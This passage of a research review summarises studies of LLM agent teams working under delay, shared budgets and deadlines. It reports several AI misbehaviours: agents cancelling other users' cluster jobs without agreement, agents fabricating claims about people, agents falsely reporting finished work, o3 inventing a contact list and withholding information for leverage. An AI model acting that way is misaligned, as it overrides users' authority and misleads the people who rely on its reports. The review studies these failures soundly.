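| Qwen-3.5 27B | 0.2 s | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
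| Rule-based program | about 0 s | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that cooperative tasks are especially sensitive to delay. The two slowest models did lose a larger share of their scores in a team than alone. At 40 milliseconds, Gemini-3.1 Pro kept about 5% of its score in the team level and 17% alone, although it lost slightly more points alone (0.77 compared with 0.74). Of the two faster models, Gemma kept about a third of its score in both levels, and Qwen kept a larger share in a team than alone. Slow decisions therefore explain most of the lost score, and the evidence that delay also harms teamwork itself is mixed.

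In the continuous mode, slow decisions leave an agent idle as well as acting on outdated information, because each decision controls a single step of the game and the agent then stands still until it makes another. A Gemini agent that needs 3.2 seconds per decision makes about 93 decisions in five minutes. At 40 milliseconds per step, it is active for less than four seconds, so it would collect few coins even if all its information were current. Shooting accuracy is better evidence of outdated information than coin counts are, because an idle agent fires no shots. Gemini's accuracy fell from 82% in the paused mode to 23% at 40 milliseconds, presumably because its targets had moved by the time it fired.

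In a fast task, a weaker model that answers quickly can be the better teammate. Qwen-3.5 27B got about a quarter of Gemini's score in the paused team level, but nearly three times Gemini's score at 40 milliseconds. The rule-based program beat every model in the team level once the game ran continuously, because it responded almost instantly.

*Multi-agent Framework for Time-Sensitive Complementary Collaboration in Minecraft* (Yi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied a slower world, with 634 tasks for teams of two to eight agents. The agents differ in their tools, speed and range of vision, so they usually need one another. In some tasks they must build a shelter before lava, water or snow reaches them. In others they mine blocks that vanish after a while, or fight a boss monster that keeps summoning helpers. Agents had an average of 44, 33 and 25 seconds in the three types of task before something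 irreversible happened. A call to the model took about 20 seconds, so they could often make only one or two decisions in that time.

The table shows how often GPT-5.1 teams succeeded. In some teams a central planner directed the agents, while in others the agents planned separately and negotiated. The last column gives the results of a conventional program that had full information about the environment and used scheduling rules written by people.

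| Task | Central planner, paused | Central planner, continuous | Separate planners, paused | Separate planners, continuous | Program with full information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build a shelter | 42% | 15% | 24% | 2% | 91% |
| Mine vanishing blocks | 62% | 5% | 54% | 0% | 80% |
| Fight a boss | 28% | 6% | 40% | 3% | 59% |

The paused mode helps to separate bad plans from late ones. For vanishing blocks, the central planner was 18 points behind the program when the game waited for it and lost another 57 when the game didn't wait, so most of its shortfall came from delay. For shelters, the gap was 49 points in the paused mode, and delay added 27. The 49-point gap reflects more than poor planning, because the program knew from the start where the disaster would come from.

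Adding agents raised success in mining and fighting, where a larger team could do more work, but tended to lower it in building shelters, because every member had to survive and a larger team needed a larger shelter.

The very low rates in continuous play depend heavily on the 20-second calls, and a faster connection or a smaller model could change them a great deal. The comparison between how long an agent takes to decide and how long its information stays valid should carry over to other tasks.

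### Out-of-date code

Information can also become outdated in ordinary office work. In *SyncMind*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied programming agents whose colleagues had changed the shared code since the agents last saw it. They built 24,332 cases from the histories of 21 real software projects, each with an old version of a function that no longer works with the rest of the code. They tested seven models from 2024 on 300 of these cases, giving each agent 30 turns to find and repair the mismatch. The agent could inspect the code, propose a solution or ask a simulated colleague who knew exactly what had changed.

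Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, repairing 28% of cases alone and 34% when it could ask the colleague. Yet no model spent more than 5% of its turns asking for help. Agents tended to ask earlier in successful attempts, with 86–100% of their questions coming in the first half, compared with 56–98% in failed ones.

In a separate test, GPT-4o mini repaired 86% of cases when it received the colleague's complete instructions at the start, compared with about 4% when it worked alone. This suggests that the agent could often have made the repair once it knew what was needed. An ordinary status update would help less, because the instructions explained how to make the repair.

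Extra time barely helped most agents. With 50 turns instead of 30, Llama-3.1-70B working alone repaired 3.7 percentage points more of the cases, while Llama-3.1-8B did no better. Tripling an imaginary budget that had been too small to cover 30 turns changed agents' success rates by between −0.7 and +1.7 points. Doubling or halving the price of the colleague's help hardly affected how often agents asked for it.

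Guo and colleagues interpret this as a lack of awareness of resources. The results with extra turns are weak evidence for that, because a stuck agent gains nothing from more attempts, however well it understands the limit. The agents' indifference to the price of help is stronger evidence, because they asked so seldom that they had plenty of room to ask more when help became cheaper. But the experiment counted time in turns, not seconds, and its 2024 models may be a poor guide to current ones.

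### Late retaliation

When agents' interests conflict, stale information also changes which choice benefits an agent most. Nishimoto and colleagues had two LLM agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma for 60 seconds, choosing once a second whether to cooperate or defect. Each second, two cooperators earn 3 points each, two defectors earn 1 each, and an agent that defects against a cooperator earns 5. When an agent switches its choice, the switch takes effect and becomes visible to the partner only after a fixed delay. The partner's response is delayed by the same amount.

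With a delay of 5 seconds, a defector therefore gains 2 extra points a second for about 5 seconds, or about 10 points. With a delay of 20 seconds, the gain is about 40 points.

With both GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, mutual cooperation was most common with no delay, dropped substantially at 5 and 10 seconds, and partly recovered at 15 and 20 seconds. The arithmetic above suggests that it should instead keep falling as the delay grows. Exploitation, in which one agent defects while the other cooperates, moved in the opposite direction to mutual cooperation, and mutual defection changed little.

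The researchers explain this U-shape through retaliation. With no delay, defection brings an immediate response, so the defector doesn't benefit. A moderate delay makes defection worthwhile. These agents also tended to answer defection with defection and soon return to cooperation. Because responses arrived late, an agent often punished a partner that had already resumed cooperating, and that partner then retaliated. With a long delay, these chains are less common because each response takes so long.

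A delay can mislead an agent about its partner. In a trial with a 5-second delay, one agent noted that its partner hadn't retaliated, took this as a sign of patience, and chose to defect. The prompt had explained the delay, and the agent's only instruction was to maximise its own reward.

A simpler explanation for the recovery at long delays may be that the trials were short. Each trial lasted 60 seconds, and the researchers measured behaviour in the last 20. With a 20-second delay, the agents had to make their choices for that period between seconds 20 and 40, when they had seen only what their partner chose in the first 20 seconds, so they had time to respond to one another only once. With a 5-second delay, they could respond to one another several times before the measurement began. A longer trial might have left more room for retaliation at the 20-second delay and shown less recovery.

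The researchers also reproduced the U-shape in a simple simulation. Its agents copied their partner's last move 80% or 90% of the time, and otherwise defected with a probability proportional to the delay. With the settings used, that probability reaches 100% at a delay of 5 or 10 seconds, so temptation in the simulation stops growing at about the point where cooperation starts to recover. The experiment doesn't show that temptation levels off in the same way for language models, so this explanation is possible but unconfirmed.

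Each delay had only ten trials, and both agents had the same assigned personality, with high agreeableness, low conscientiousness and high neuroticism. The explanation depends on the agents' forgiveness, which therefore came partly from the prompt. Less forgiving agents might have settled into lasting mutual defection. The results give no good reason to lengthen a delay in the hope of better cooperation.

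The initial fall is more convincing because it is consistent with the payoffs and with research on people. Nishimoto and colleagues cite a 2012 experiment by Friedman and Oprea, in which faster reactions led to more cooperation in a continuous dilemma. They also cite Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers, who proved that players can sustain cooperation despite delayed observation if they wait long enough before responding. An LLM agent could follow the same rule, which would at least stop it from punishing a partner that had already changed its behavior, but Nishimoto and colleagues didn't test this.

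### The price of a message

Teammates could correct much of this outdated information by talking more, but talking takes time. In Minecraft, the agents with separate planners proposed who should do what, waited for answers and then acted. If a proposal and a reply each need one 20-second call, 40 seconds pass before anyone moves, and a block that lasts 33 seconds disappears before then. Yi and colleagues found that these teams spent most of their time planning.

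The amount of communication also grows quickly with the size of the team. If every agent writes to every other agent, one round takes 2 messages in a pair and 56 in a team of eight. As the Minecraft teams grew, messages and calls to the model increased rapidly, and many runs approached a 40-minute cut-off even though the game paused while agents were thinking.

A central planner avoids the negotiation, and it did better than separate planners in most of the Minecraft comparisons. But its agents stood idle while it decided. They also waited for one another, because the planner needed everyone's report before making the next plan. The share of time lost this way rose with team size.

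In the shooting game, central control slowed each decision. A single Gemini-3.1 Pro model controlling all four characters took 4.9 seconds instead of 3.2, because it had to read four views and write four sets of actions. Wang and colleagues found that central control improved scores when the game was paused, but helped much less at 250 milliseconds and little or not at all at 40 milliseconds.

Something similar happened when Gemini agents each had a memory and several steps of reasoning. Their decisions took 5.9 seconds, and at 40 milliseconds they did worse than agents without these additions. The same additions helped Qwen-3.5 9B, a much faster model. Its decision time rose only from about 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, and its team score at 250 milliseconds rose from 0.00 to 0.05. That score is still very low, but it suggests that extra thought can help when it adds only a fraction of a second.

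Sending a message uses teammates' time as well as the sender's. *COOP²* models this with an environment that advances only when every agent has an active plan. An agent that receives a message goes back to reasoning, so a message to four teammates can interrupt all four. If they need 5, 6, 7 and 20 seconds to reconsider at the same time, the whole team loses 20 seconds of its limited time.

The same researchers propose a method that opens a conversation only when a program predicts that a task will fail. Before the agents act, the program groups them by intended task and estimates whether their plans will meet the task's conditions. For example, a heavy object may need two agents to lift it at the same moment, or a task may need a tool that only one agent has. If the program predicts a failure, it opens a temporary channel for the agents involved and sends them a message identifying the condition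 at risk. They can bring in other agents if necessary. The program then waits a while before opening another channel for that task, so the same problem can't trigger repeated discussions.

*COOP²* reports that the method improved task success across two environments and three communication structures, though agents took longer to decide and sent more messages. Talking can therefore be worth the time it takes, even under time pressure, when it concerns an identified problem. The method needs conditions that a program can check, and these are easier to specify in a game than in a loosely defined office task. Long discussions also helped Gemini agents in the dining philosophers puzzle, but the puzzle had no time limit, so the agents didn't miss meals by talking.

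### Putting the waiting into the plan

Teams can avoid some messages by deciding in advance who will wait for what. *SyncPlan* (You, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses one language model to write action sequences for all the agents in a single call, and ordinary code carries them out. A sequence can make an agent wait until a teammate reaches a certain stage or until something in the environment meets a condition. In a kitchen, for example, one cook could wait for the other to put down a plate, or for the soup to finish cooking. Only the waiting agent stops, and it can continue without anyone sending a message or calling the model again.

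Such waits can create the same circular deadlocks as in the dining philosophers puzzle, so the program checks for deadlocks at every frame of the game and requests a new plan when it finds one. A small neural network detects stale plans by checking how the objects needed for the remaining steps have changed. It requests a new plan only when it estimates that the old one no longer works. This avoids both following an outdated plan to the end and calling the language model at fixed intervals.

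You et al. tested the system in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver dishes. They also trained its language model, first on examples of good plans and then by reinforcement learning. The table compares the system with DPT-Agent, an earlier system based on language models, and with agents that learned the game by reinforcement learning alongside a varied population of partners.

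| Kitchen | SyncPlan | SyncPlan, no extra training | DPT-Agent | Trained agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.1% | 92.2% | 91.3% | 92.0% |
| Dynamic, coordination layout | 93.0% | 88.4% | 71.5% | 88.7% |
| Dynamic, ring layout | 88.3% | 76.5% | 69.3% | 96.2% |
| Dynamic, symmetric layout | 100% | 100% | 96.3% | 98.1% |

SyncPlan completed 12 percentage points more tasks than DPT-Agent on average, and about 11 points more than the best rival based on language models in each kitchen. The untrained version achieved much of the gain in the dynamic coordination layout, so the design helps even without a specially trained model. These comparisons are between whole systems, so they don't isolate the effect of the wait steps.

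The difference in speed was much larger. In the standard kitchen, SyncPlan's reported running time was 4.9 seconds and DPT-Agent's was 38 minutes. You et al. claim that SyncPlan uses less than 0.05% of the time existing coordinators take, but this is true only in comparison with the slowest ones. Compared with DPT-Agent, it uses about 0.2%. The trained agents needed less than a third of a second and did best in the ring layout. A team that can practise the exact task it will face may not need a language model.

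In Honor of Kings, a battle game with five players on each side, SyncPlan completed 86.3% of its tasks. DPT-Agent, using Gemini-3.5-Flash, completed 68.7% and took about 26 times as long. SyncPlan with the same untrained Gemini model completed 72.1%, but its results varied too much between runs to show a clear advantage over DPT-Agent, so most of the improvement in this harder game seems to have come from training.

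A countdown is far easier to add than a system like SyncPlan, and it may be enough for an agent that already has a good option. But it can't make a slow model faster or settle which of two cooks should wait. SyncPlan handles both problems by having one coordinator observe the game state and write a plan that every agent follows. This is much harder to set up when the agents work for different people.

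## How do agents acting for different people share a short budget before a deadline?

Agents that serve different people tend to waste a shared budget, even when they run on recent models and can talk to one another. The fullest evidence comes from *Worse Together*, in which Paliskara and colleagues compared such teams with a coordinator, a single agent that served everyone. They tested two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5), two versions of GPT-5.6 (sol and terra) and Qwen3.8-max.

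Their 77 scenarios fall into four environments. In 25 scenarios, researchers' agents share an overnight computing budget. In three, programmers' agents share the machines that test code before a release. In 24, agents need urgent appointments at a full clinic, and in 25, personal assistants arrange a group meal or trip. All but the three programming scenarios are planned for release as a benchmark called MAMUBench.

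In both silent and peer-to-peer teams, each user has a separate agent, but only agents in peer-to-peer teams can message one another. The two computing environments also have a solo version, in which all the work belongs to one user. Paliskara and colleagues chose requests that current models can manage individually, so a team's shortfall should mostly reflect poor coordination. They usually ran each version of a scenario at least 20 times.

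### Spending everything and finishing little

In one budget scenario, four researchers have 92 jobs on a shared cluster. The jobs need 288 million tokens in total, but the budget for the night is 100 million. The jobs all start automatically within about 25 minutes, and each takes 15 hours at its planned speed, which is nearly all the time left before the 9 a.m. deadline. If nobody intervenes, they use about 320,000 tokens a minute and exhaust the budget after a little over five hours, with each job only about a third done and few or none finished.

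The users' opening messages suggest a better plan. Nadia needs 40 tests for Monday's launch review. Viktor wants ten experiments for a paper but says the later ones add less than the first few. Omar's 40 routine checks can be cut as far as necessary, and Rosa's job can wait until Friday. Running all of Nadia's tests and five of Viktor's experiments would use 99 million tokens.

This plan works only if someone stops the other jobs early. Every hour of delay uses 12.6 million tokens, enough for seven of Nadia's tests, on work that will never finish. Omar and Rosa have already agreed to give way, and their jobs account for 162 million of the 189 million tokens that the plan has to save. Their two agents can therefore achieve most of the saving just by checking the budget and doing what Omar and Rosa suggested.

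Agents never see the values used for scoring and have to judge each job's importance from the users' messages. Averaged over the scenarios, Opus 5 coordinators reached 64% of the optimum, peer-to-peer teams 30% and silent teams 7%. The figures for Sonnet 5 were 32%, 12% and 2%. With both models, letting peers talk closed less than half of the gap between a silent team and a coordinator.

Across all five models, the coordinator beat the peer-to-peer team in 102 of 122 combinations of model and scenario. The researchers had assigned the jobs' values themselves, so they rescored the runs using random values that kept the jobs in the same order of priority, and the count hardly changed.

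Many agents in the larger teams did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen, so the larger teams had fewer active members on average. For GPT-5.6-sol, the share fell from 82% to 25%, or from about three active agents per team to four. In 96% of runs with sixteen GPT-5.6-terra agents, nobody acted during the final third of the night.

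Reading, reasoning and sending messages took no simulated time, so slow thinking can't explain this. Waiting did take time, because the clock jumped to the next scheduled event, up to 90 minutes later, if no agent had just changed a job and no message was pending. The jobs kept using tokens during these jumps.

Lower scores in larger teams were associated with lower participation, later first actions and, most strongly, more tokens spent on unfinished jobs. The regression doesn't establish what caused the lower scores. The larger teams also worked on different scenarios, which may explain part of the difference.

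The cluster's rules let anyone cancel any job, and some agents stopped other people's jobs. GPT and Qwen agents stopped a peer's job without getting agreement first or giving notice afterward between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, depending on the model. Sonnet 5 agents did this 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did.

Runs with these takeovers usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. Someone had to stop the less important jobs, and the score doesn't count the harm to a user who wakes up to find their job stopped. The number of takeovers is uncertain because the researchers used Sonnet 5 to classify from the transcripts whether the owner had agreed, and didn't compare its classifications with human ones.

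### Choosing what to leave out of a release

The programming scenarios present a similar choice. Four users each want an agent to repair a proposed change to shared code and merge it before a release. Each change must first pass automatic tests on a shared machine. In the hardest scenario, the four changes need 130 minutes of testing, but there is only one machine and 105 minutes left, so the best plan merges only three.

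On average across the three scenarios, Opus 5 teams merged 81% of the value in the best plan, compared with 92% for their coordinators. Sonnet 5 teams merged 78%, compared with 93% for their coordinators. Coordinators and team members were both told to merge the most valuable set.

Coordinators merged the more valuable of two changes first in 97–100% of pairs. Teams did so in only 19–49%, while a random order would average about 50%. The queue was first come, first served, so an easy repair could be merged before an important one unless the agents agreed otherwise.

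### Urgent patients and scattered facts

The clinic's calendar is already full, so to fit in an urgent patient, an agent has to move a routine appointment, then rebook and notify the displaced patient. Paliskara and colleagues count a success only if the urgent patient has an appointment by the deadline and the displaced patient has a new one. Each caller has a separate agent, so a team has between 17 and 52 members.

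Every scenario has two versions, one with the facts assembled and one with them scattered. In one example, Dennis Ashfold takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and needs a blood test on the day he starts any medicine that interacts with it. In the assembled version, he calls to say that he has started an antibiotic that interacts with warfarin and needs the test today. In the scattered version, he only asks to postpone next week's test. More than an hour later, his daughter calls a different agent about her inhaler and mentions his new antibiotic in passing.

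The table shows the success rates.

| Model | Team, assembled facts | Coordinator, assembled facts | Team, scattered facts | Coordinator, scattered facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 71.1% | 83.3% | 70.2% | 84.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.2% | 88.7% | 44.8% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 92.8% | 96.8% | 56.9% | 92.6% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 89.6% | 89.9% | 44.9% | 70.2% |
| Qwen3.8-max | 82.5% | 92.1% | 67.9% | 76.3% |

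For GPT-5.6-sol, scattering the facts widened the gap between the team and the coordinator from 4 points to almost 36. For Opus 5 and Qwen, the gap was about as large when a single call contained everything, so lost information can't be the main reason their teams fell short.

When facts were scattered among agents, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end of the run for 80% of the patients that Opus 5 teams missed. That agent may have learned the last fact too late to help, but for 57% of the missed patients, the agent handling the patient had every fact when it last acted. Opus 5 agents often booked a later day instead of moving a routine visit. Sonnet 5 agents more often suggested the waiting list, self-care or the emergency department. Missing information mattered more for Sonnet 5 teams, since an agent eventually had all the facts for only 47% of the patients they missed.

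Messages didn't reliably help here. On the runs that both kinds of team completed, silent teams did at least as well as peer-to-peer teams with every model except GPT-5.6-terra. Opus 5 teams succeeded 81.0% of the time without messages and 69.5% with them. The silent agents still shared the calendar and could leave notes on a patient's record.

The simulation may also have put agents that sent messages at a disadvantage. Sending a message ended an agent's turn, so if an agent wrote to a colleague before booking, its patient had no appointment while others acted. The comparison rests on five silent runs per scenario, but the difference for Opus 5 is large enough that it is probably not due to chance.

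### Group orders and unread messages

The personal assistants have a real-time deadline of 21 minutes to agree on an order or booking. Each scenario is built around one user's request. In one, four colleagues share a $92 dinner budget. Darius, who has coeliac disease, left his assistant a note asking the group not to spend the budget on the certified gluten-free menu for him. He says two gluten-free side dishes are enough, and he wants the others to eat properly. An order that follows his note costs $91.90.

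With Opus 5, coordinators honoured the request in 88% of runs and peer-to-peer teams in 44%. With Sonnet 5, the figures were 75% and 37%. Silent teams rarely honoured it. The coordinator could read everyone's notes, whereas assistants in peer-to-peer teams had to pass the request on.

Teams nearly always passed the request on, but often too late to matter. In 94–99% of the runs that ended in an order or booking, someone had sent the request to the assistant that placed the order or booking. That assistant had the message in its context (the text a model works from) in only 47–67% of those runs. Messages reached an assistant only after its current turn ended, so it could place an order while the request was still waiting. Teams honoured the request 56–68% of the time when the assistant had it in context, and 19–36% of the time when it didn't.

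Assistants also undid each other's work. In 65–77% of runs, depending on the model, an assistant made an edit that went against the request, such as removing a dish the user had asked for. One run with Sonnet 5 contained 519 of these edits.

Opus 5 also checked the Claude teams' transcripts for fabrications, meaning claims about a person that nothing available to the speaker supported. It found at least one in 58% of Opus 5 runs and 53% of Sonnet 5 runs. A program confirmed that each quoted claim appeared in the transcript, and Opus 5 then looked for evidence that might support it. This guards against invented quotations, but Opus 5 could still make the same mistake in both checks. The published rates cover only teams, so they don't show whether a coordinator would fabricate less. Paliskara and colleagues also didn't establish that the fabrications or the contrary edits caused the poor results.

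### What helped

For the computing budget, the researchers added a team lead to the Claude teams, an extra agent with no jobs of its own. In some versions only the lead could change jobs, while in others it could only advise. Every version beat the team without a lead at every team size, by 13 to 57 percentage points. When the lead was also told to rank jobs strictly by their value relative to the resources they used, teams of four and eight outperformed the coordinator.

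Leads that could only advise were successful, which suggests that the teams mainly lacked someone responsible for deciding. The sizes of the gains are less certain, because provider errors forced the researchers to discard many runs. In one of the main versions with Sonnet 5, they discarded 121 of the 200 runs with four users.

A lead wasn't enough in the programming environment. This table shows the share of the best plan's value that agents merged in the hardest scenario, which had one test machine.

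| Version | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 79% | 79% |
| Team | 65% | 55% |
| Team with an uninstructed lead | 38% | 44% |
| Team that knows the release manager's priority order | 97% | 67% |
| Same, and the owner of the last change must stand down | 83% | 95% |
| Team and lead that know the priority order | 45% | 67% |
| Same, and the lead's first post drops the last change | 95% | 96% |

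Adding a lead without instructions made results worse, possibly because agents waited for its decisions while the machine stood idle. Knowing the priority order was enough for Opus 5, but Sonnet 5 also needed an instruction to drop the last change. The only version that did well with both models had a lead, a priority order and an immediate decision about what to leave out. It averaged 97% for each model across all three scenarios. The four versions with a stated order had only four or five runs per scenario, so the differences between them may not replicate.

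At the clinic, the best set of instructions had three rules. The first told agents not to send an urgent patient away without a same-day appointment, and reminded them that they could take a routine visit's slot. The second told them to act on information about a patient even if it came from someone else's call. The third told them to book the appointment before doing anything else, including sending messages. Success rose from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5 teams and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet 5 teams.

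For the personal assistants, the most effective measures didn't rely on the agents following advice. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed team runs, and left some unchanged to check how many recoveries could be due to luck alone. The table shows how often the team honoured the request in the reruns.

| Change | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a lead can place the order | 47.4% | 29.4% |
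| Assistant must read waiting messages before ordering | 73.1% | 62.3% |
| Same, plus notes on each person's items and approval by each assistant | 78.9% | 72.0% |

Giving one assistant control of the order did nothing by itself, because that assistant could still order before reading its messages. The forced reading addressed the delay directly. These rates come only from runs that had already failed once, so they can't be compared with the coordinator's 88% and 75%.

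Written house rules helped less. They barred assistants from changing another person's items without permission and from ordering before everyone had something in the cart. In new runs, Opus 5 teams improved from 44% to 58% and Sonnet 5 teams from 37% to 61%. More than 90% of the contrary edits to other people's items still came before any message from that person's assistant.

### Whether the coordinator had the same help

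Several instructed teams beat the coordinator, but it hadn't received their instructions. The table compares the three remedies for which the researchers reported overall averages on complete sets of scenarios.

| Remedy | Model | Team before | Team after | Coordinator without the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead, priority order and early cut | Opus 5 | 81% | 97% | 92% |
| Lead, priority order and early cut | Sonnet 5 | 78% | 97% | 93% |
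| Clinic rules | Opus 5 | 70.5% | 95.3% | 84.3% |
| Clinic rules | Sonnet 5 | 65.3% | 91.8% | 74.2% |
| House rules for assistants | Opus 5 | 44% | 58% | 88% |
| House rules for assistants | Sonnet 5 | 37% | 61% | 75% |

The clinic's coordinator received none of the three rules. At least two of them could also have helped a single agent, because an agent that has all the information can still send a patient to the waiting list.

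The mismatch was also large for the computing budget. Every lead had instructions to put tokens where they would do the most good, avoid an equal split and decide within fifteen minutes. The coordinator's instructions ended with a request to do its best for everyone. The score counts only the value of finished jobs, so a coordinator that divided the budget more evenly would lose points for following a reasonable reading of its instructions.

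In the programming environment, the coordinator had the goal of merging the most valuable set of changes but did not have the release manager's order. It already merged changes in almost perfect order of value, so the release manager's order alone might not have helped much. Yet it reached only 79% with one test machine, and telling it to drop the last change at the start might have improved that.

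These experiments therefore show that good instructions can make a team outperform a coordinator that lacks them. They didn't compare a team and a coordinator with the same instructions, so they don't show whether the team would still do better.

The clinic rules may also fit these scenarios unusually well. From the rule about other people's calls, agents learn that relatives' records are filed under the caller's family name, which is what an agent needs to know to connect Karen Ashfold's call with her father's record. The researchers used language models to refine their instructions and tested the clinic rules on the same 24 scenarios as the original teams. On the other hand, they had screened the clinic scenarios to ensure a Sonnet 5 coordinator could reach 80%, which may have favoured the coordinator in the original comparison.

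### How much scarcity and deadlines explain

All four environments were short of something from the start, and teams handled the same shortages worse than a coordinator did. The experiment can't show how much of the teams' shortfall came from scarcity, because there was no version with plenty for everyone.

In the programming scenarios, teams trailed their coordinator by more when they had one test machine than when they had two. Opus 5 teams trailed by 9 points in both two-machine scenarios and by 14 in the one-machine scenario. Sonnet 5 teams trailed by 10 or 11 points with two machines and by 24 with one. Greater scarcity may have reduced cooperation, but there were only three scenarios, and they also differed in how long the tests took.

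The users were simulated and had little room to intervene. Nadia's main replies came from a script, the clinic's callers answered questions on seven fixed topics, and the diners told their assistants not to wait for them. Real colleagues might have settled a conflict between their agents in a two-minute conversation, and might also have objected to takeovers that raised the team's score.

The explanations for the teams' failures came mostly from reading transcripts and logs after the runs, so many are plausible but unproven. The remedies provide stronger evidence because the researchers changed the conditions and measured the results. Results improved when the researchers forced assistants to read their messages, which supports the view that early ordering caused many of the failures.

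Agents in less controlled settings show similar behaviour without an obvious shortage. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six agents for two weeks while twenty researchers tried to make them fail. Four agents used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each had an owner, its own virtual machine, and access to email and chat. The eleven main case studies include agents caught in loops that wasted computing resources. Some agents also reported that they had finished work when the state of the system showed they had not.

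The agents that Shapira and colleagues describe had no shared budget and no deadline for a joint task. Even so, they rarely took the initiative and tended to ask their owners for detailed instructions, including when ordered to act independently. Faulty scheduling software may explain some of this, although the researchers saw no increase in initiative after fixing it.

The AI Village is a public project in which agents from several companies pursue open-ended goals, each with its own computer and a shared group chat. The agents usually work towards one assigned goal, so they resemble a single team more than a set of assistants for different people. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* reports that OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts for an event, and the group lost more than eight hours because the other agents accepted it. In a few separate trials, one agent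 working alone was typically about as effective as the whole village. Tekofsky warns that these are examples of what can happen, not controlled measurements.

By 2026 the village had grown to 27 agents running eight hours a day. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes agents that kept adding to their plans and others that stopped early. The agents once took five minutes to turn a scavenger hunt into a worldwide project with buried time capsules and environmental sensors. When one agent announced it was finishing for the day, others often did the same. Claude Sonnet 4.5 once quit 80 minutes early after a series of technical problems. The organisers eventually added automatic reminders for idle agents.

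These agents had time left, so a deadline can't explain why they stopped. Agents can evidently fall idle or spread false claims without a shortage. In the computing scenarios, idleness does far more harm during a shortage because the jobs start by themselves, and every hour of waiting uses up tokens needed for more important work.

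## Do more capable models work together more reliably?

More capable models work together better when the problem is misunderstanding, but not reliably otherwise. Paliskara and colleagues tested teams that ran on some of the strongest models of 2026, and these teams still performed worse than a single coordinator. An agent can fail its team because it is unable to do what the team needs or because it is unwilling, and there is no obvious reason a stronger model should be more willing.

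### Unable or unwilling

The two causes are hard to separate in a social dilemma, because an agent that refuses to help may just be protecting its own payoff. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* removes that motive. Ten copies of one model work in a simulated company for 20 rounds, with 100 pieces of information divided among them. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task needs four specific pieces. Agents can request pieces, send them to others and submit finished tasks as often as they like. A public directory lists who holds what. Sending a piece carries no penalty, and the sender keeps a copy. The prompt tells every agent to cooperate and maximise the company's total revenue.

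The best plan is for each agent to ask every holder of the information it needs, answer every request and submit each task as soon as it is complete. An agent that asks in one round can submit in the next, so it finishes two tasks every two rounds. Ten agents can therefore complete about 200 tasks in ten of these two-round cycles. A program that followed this plan averaged 204, slightly more because copies of the information gradually spread. Teams of o3-mini completed 50% of that number, while teams of o3, the stronger model, completed only 17%.

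To find out why, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one version, software asked every holder for every missing piece, so any remaining loss should come from how the agents answered. In the other, software answered every request truthfully, so any remaining loss should come from failing to ask or to submit. The table gives the share of the best possible result, averaged over five runs.

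| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash did well when software asked the questions, but badly when it had to ask them itself, so its problem was ability rather than unwillingness to cooperate. o3 was able to do the job, since it reached 95% when it was guaranteed answers, but it stayed at 15% when the result depended on its own answers. Its written reasoning fits the explanation that it was unwilling to cooperate, because it treated information as something to bargain with even though it had nothing to gain from bargaining. About 39% of its recorded thoughts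 contained language about withholding information, gaining leverage or putting its own tasks first, while none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's did.

The researchers also class o3-mini as unwilling, which is less convincing. With nothing automated, it answered 95% of the requests it received. Only 0.1% of its thoughts contained similar language, even though the runs they came from averaged just 27 finished tasks. Automation may have made its job harder. If each agent starts with ten pieces, it receives about seven automated requests in the first round, and more as copies spread and the software asks every holder. The agents also still had to submit their own work, and o3-mini submitted only 61% of the tasks it had everything for, down from 95%. An agent that doesn't submit finished work isn't withholding anything from its teammates, so the automated requests isolate willingness less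 cleanly than the design suggests.

The paper's title is based partly on a comparison of team performance with Chatbot Arena ratings, which measure how people rank models' answers. The correlation was 0.16, but with only eight models, the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.6 to 0.8, so a fairly strong relationship in either direction remains possible. The results do show that a capable model can fail at something that is easy and requires no sacrifice.

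Larger teams completed a smaller share of the tasks they could have. When teams grew from ten agents to 20, Gemini 2.5 Pro's share fell from 79% to 73% and Claude Sonnet 4's from 65% to 51%. DeepSeek-R1 completed 84 tasks with ten agents and 82 with 20, although the best plan for 20 agents completes about 400. The paper attributes the decline to agents submitting fewer of the tasks they could finish. But its submission rates for the larger teams equal total output divided by 400, so they measure the same decline and don't explain it.

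### A protocol, a bonus and less information

The researchers then tried three small changes to the information game. The first added a protocol to the prompt, telling agents to request everything they needed, answer requests and submit at once. The second paid the sender $1,000 for each piece it shared, a tenth of a task's value. The third hid teammates' revenues and the public messages. The table shows the average number of tasks completed.

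| Model | No change | Protocol | Bonus | Less information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 165 | 163 | 162 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 | 140 | 126 | 112 |
| o3-mini | 103 | 129 | 123 | 133 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 166 | 137 | 118 |
| GPT-5-mini | 79 | 157 | 137 | 117 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62 | 75 | 68 | 64 |
| o3 | 34 | 63 | 100 | 42 |
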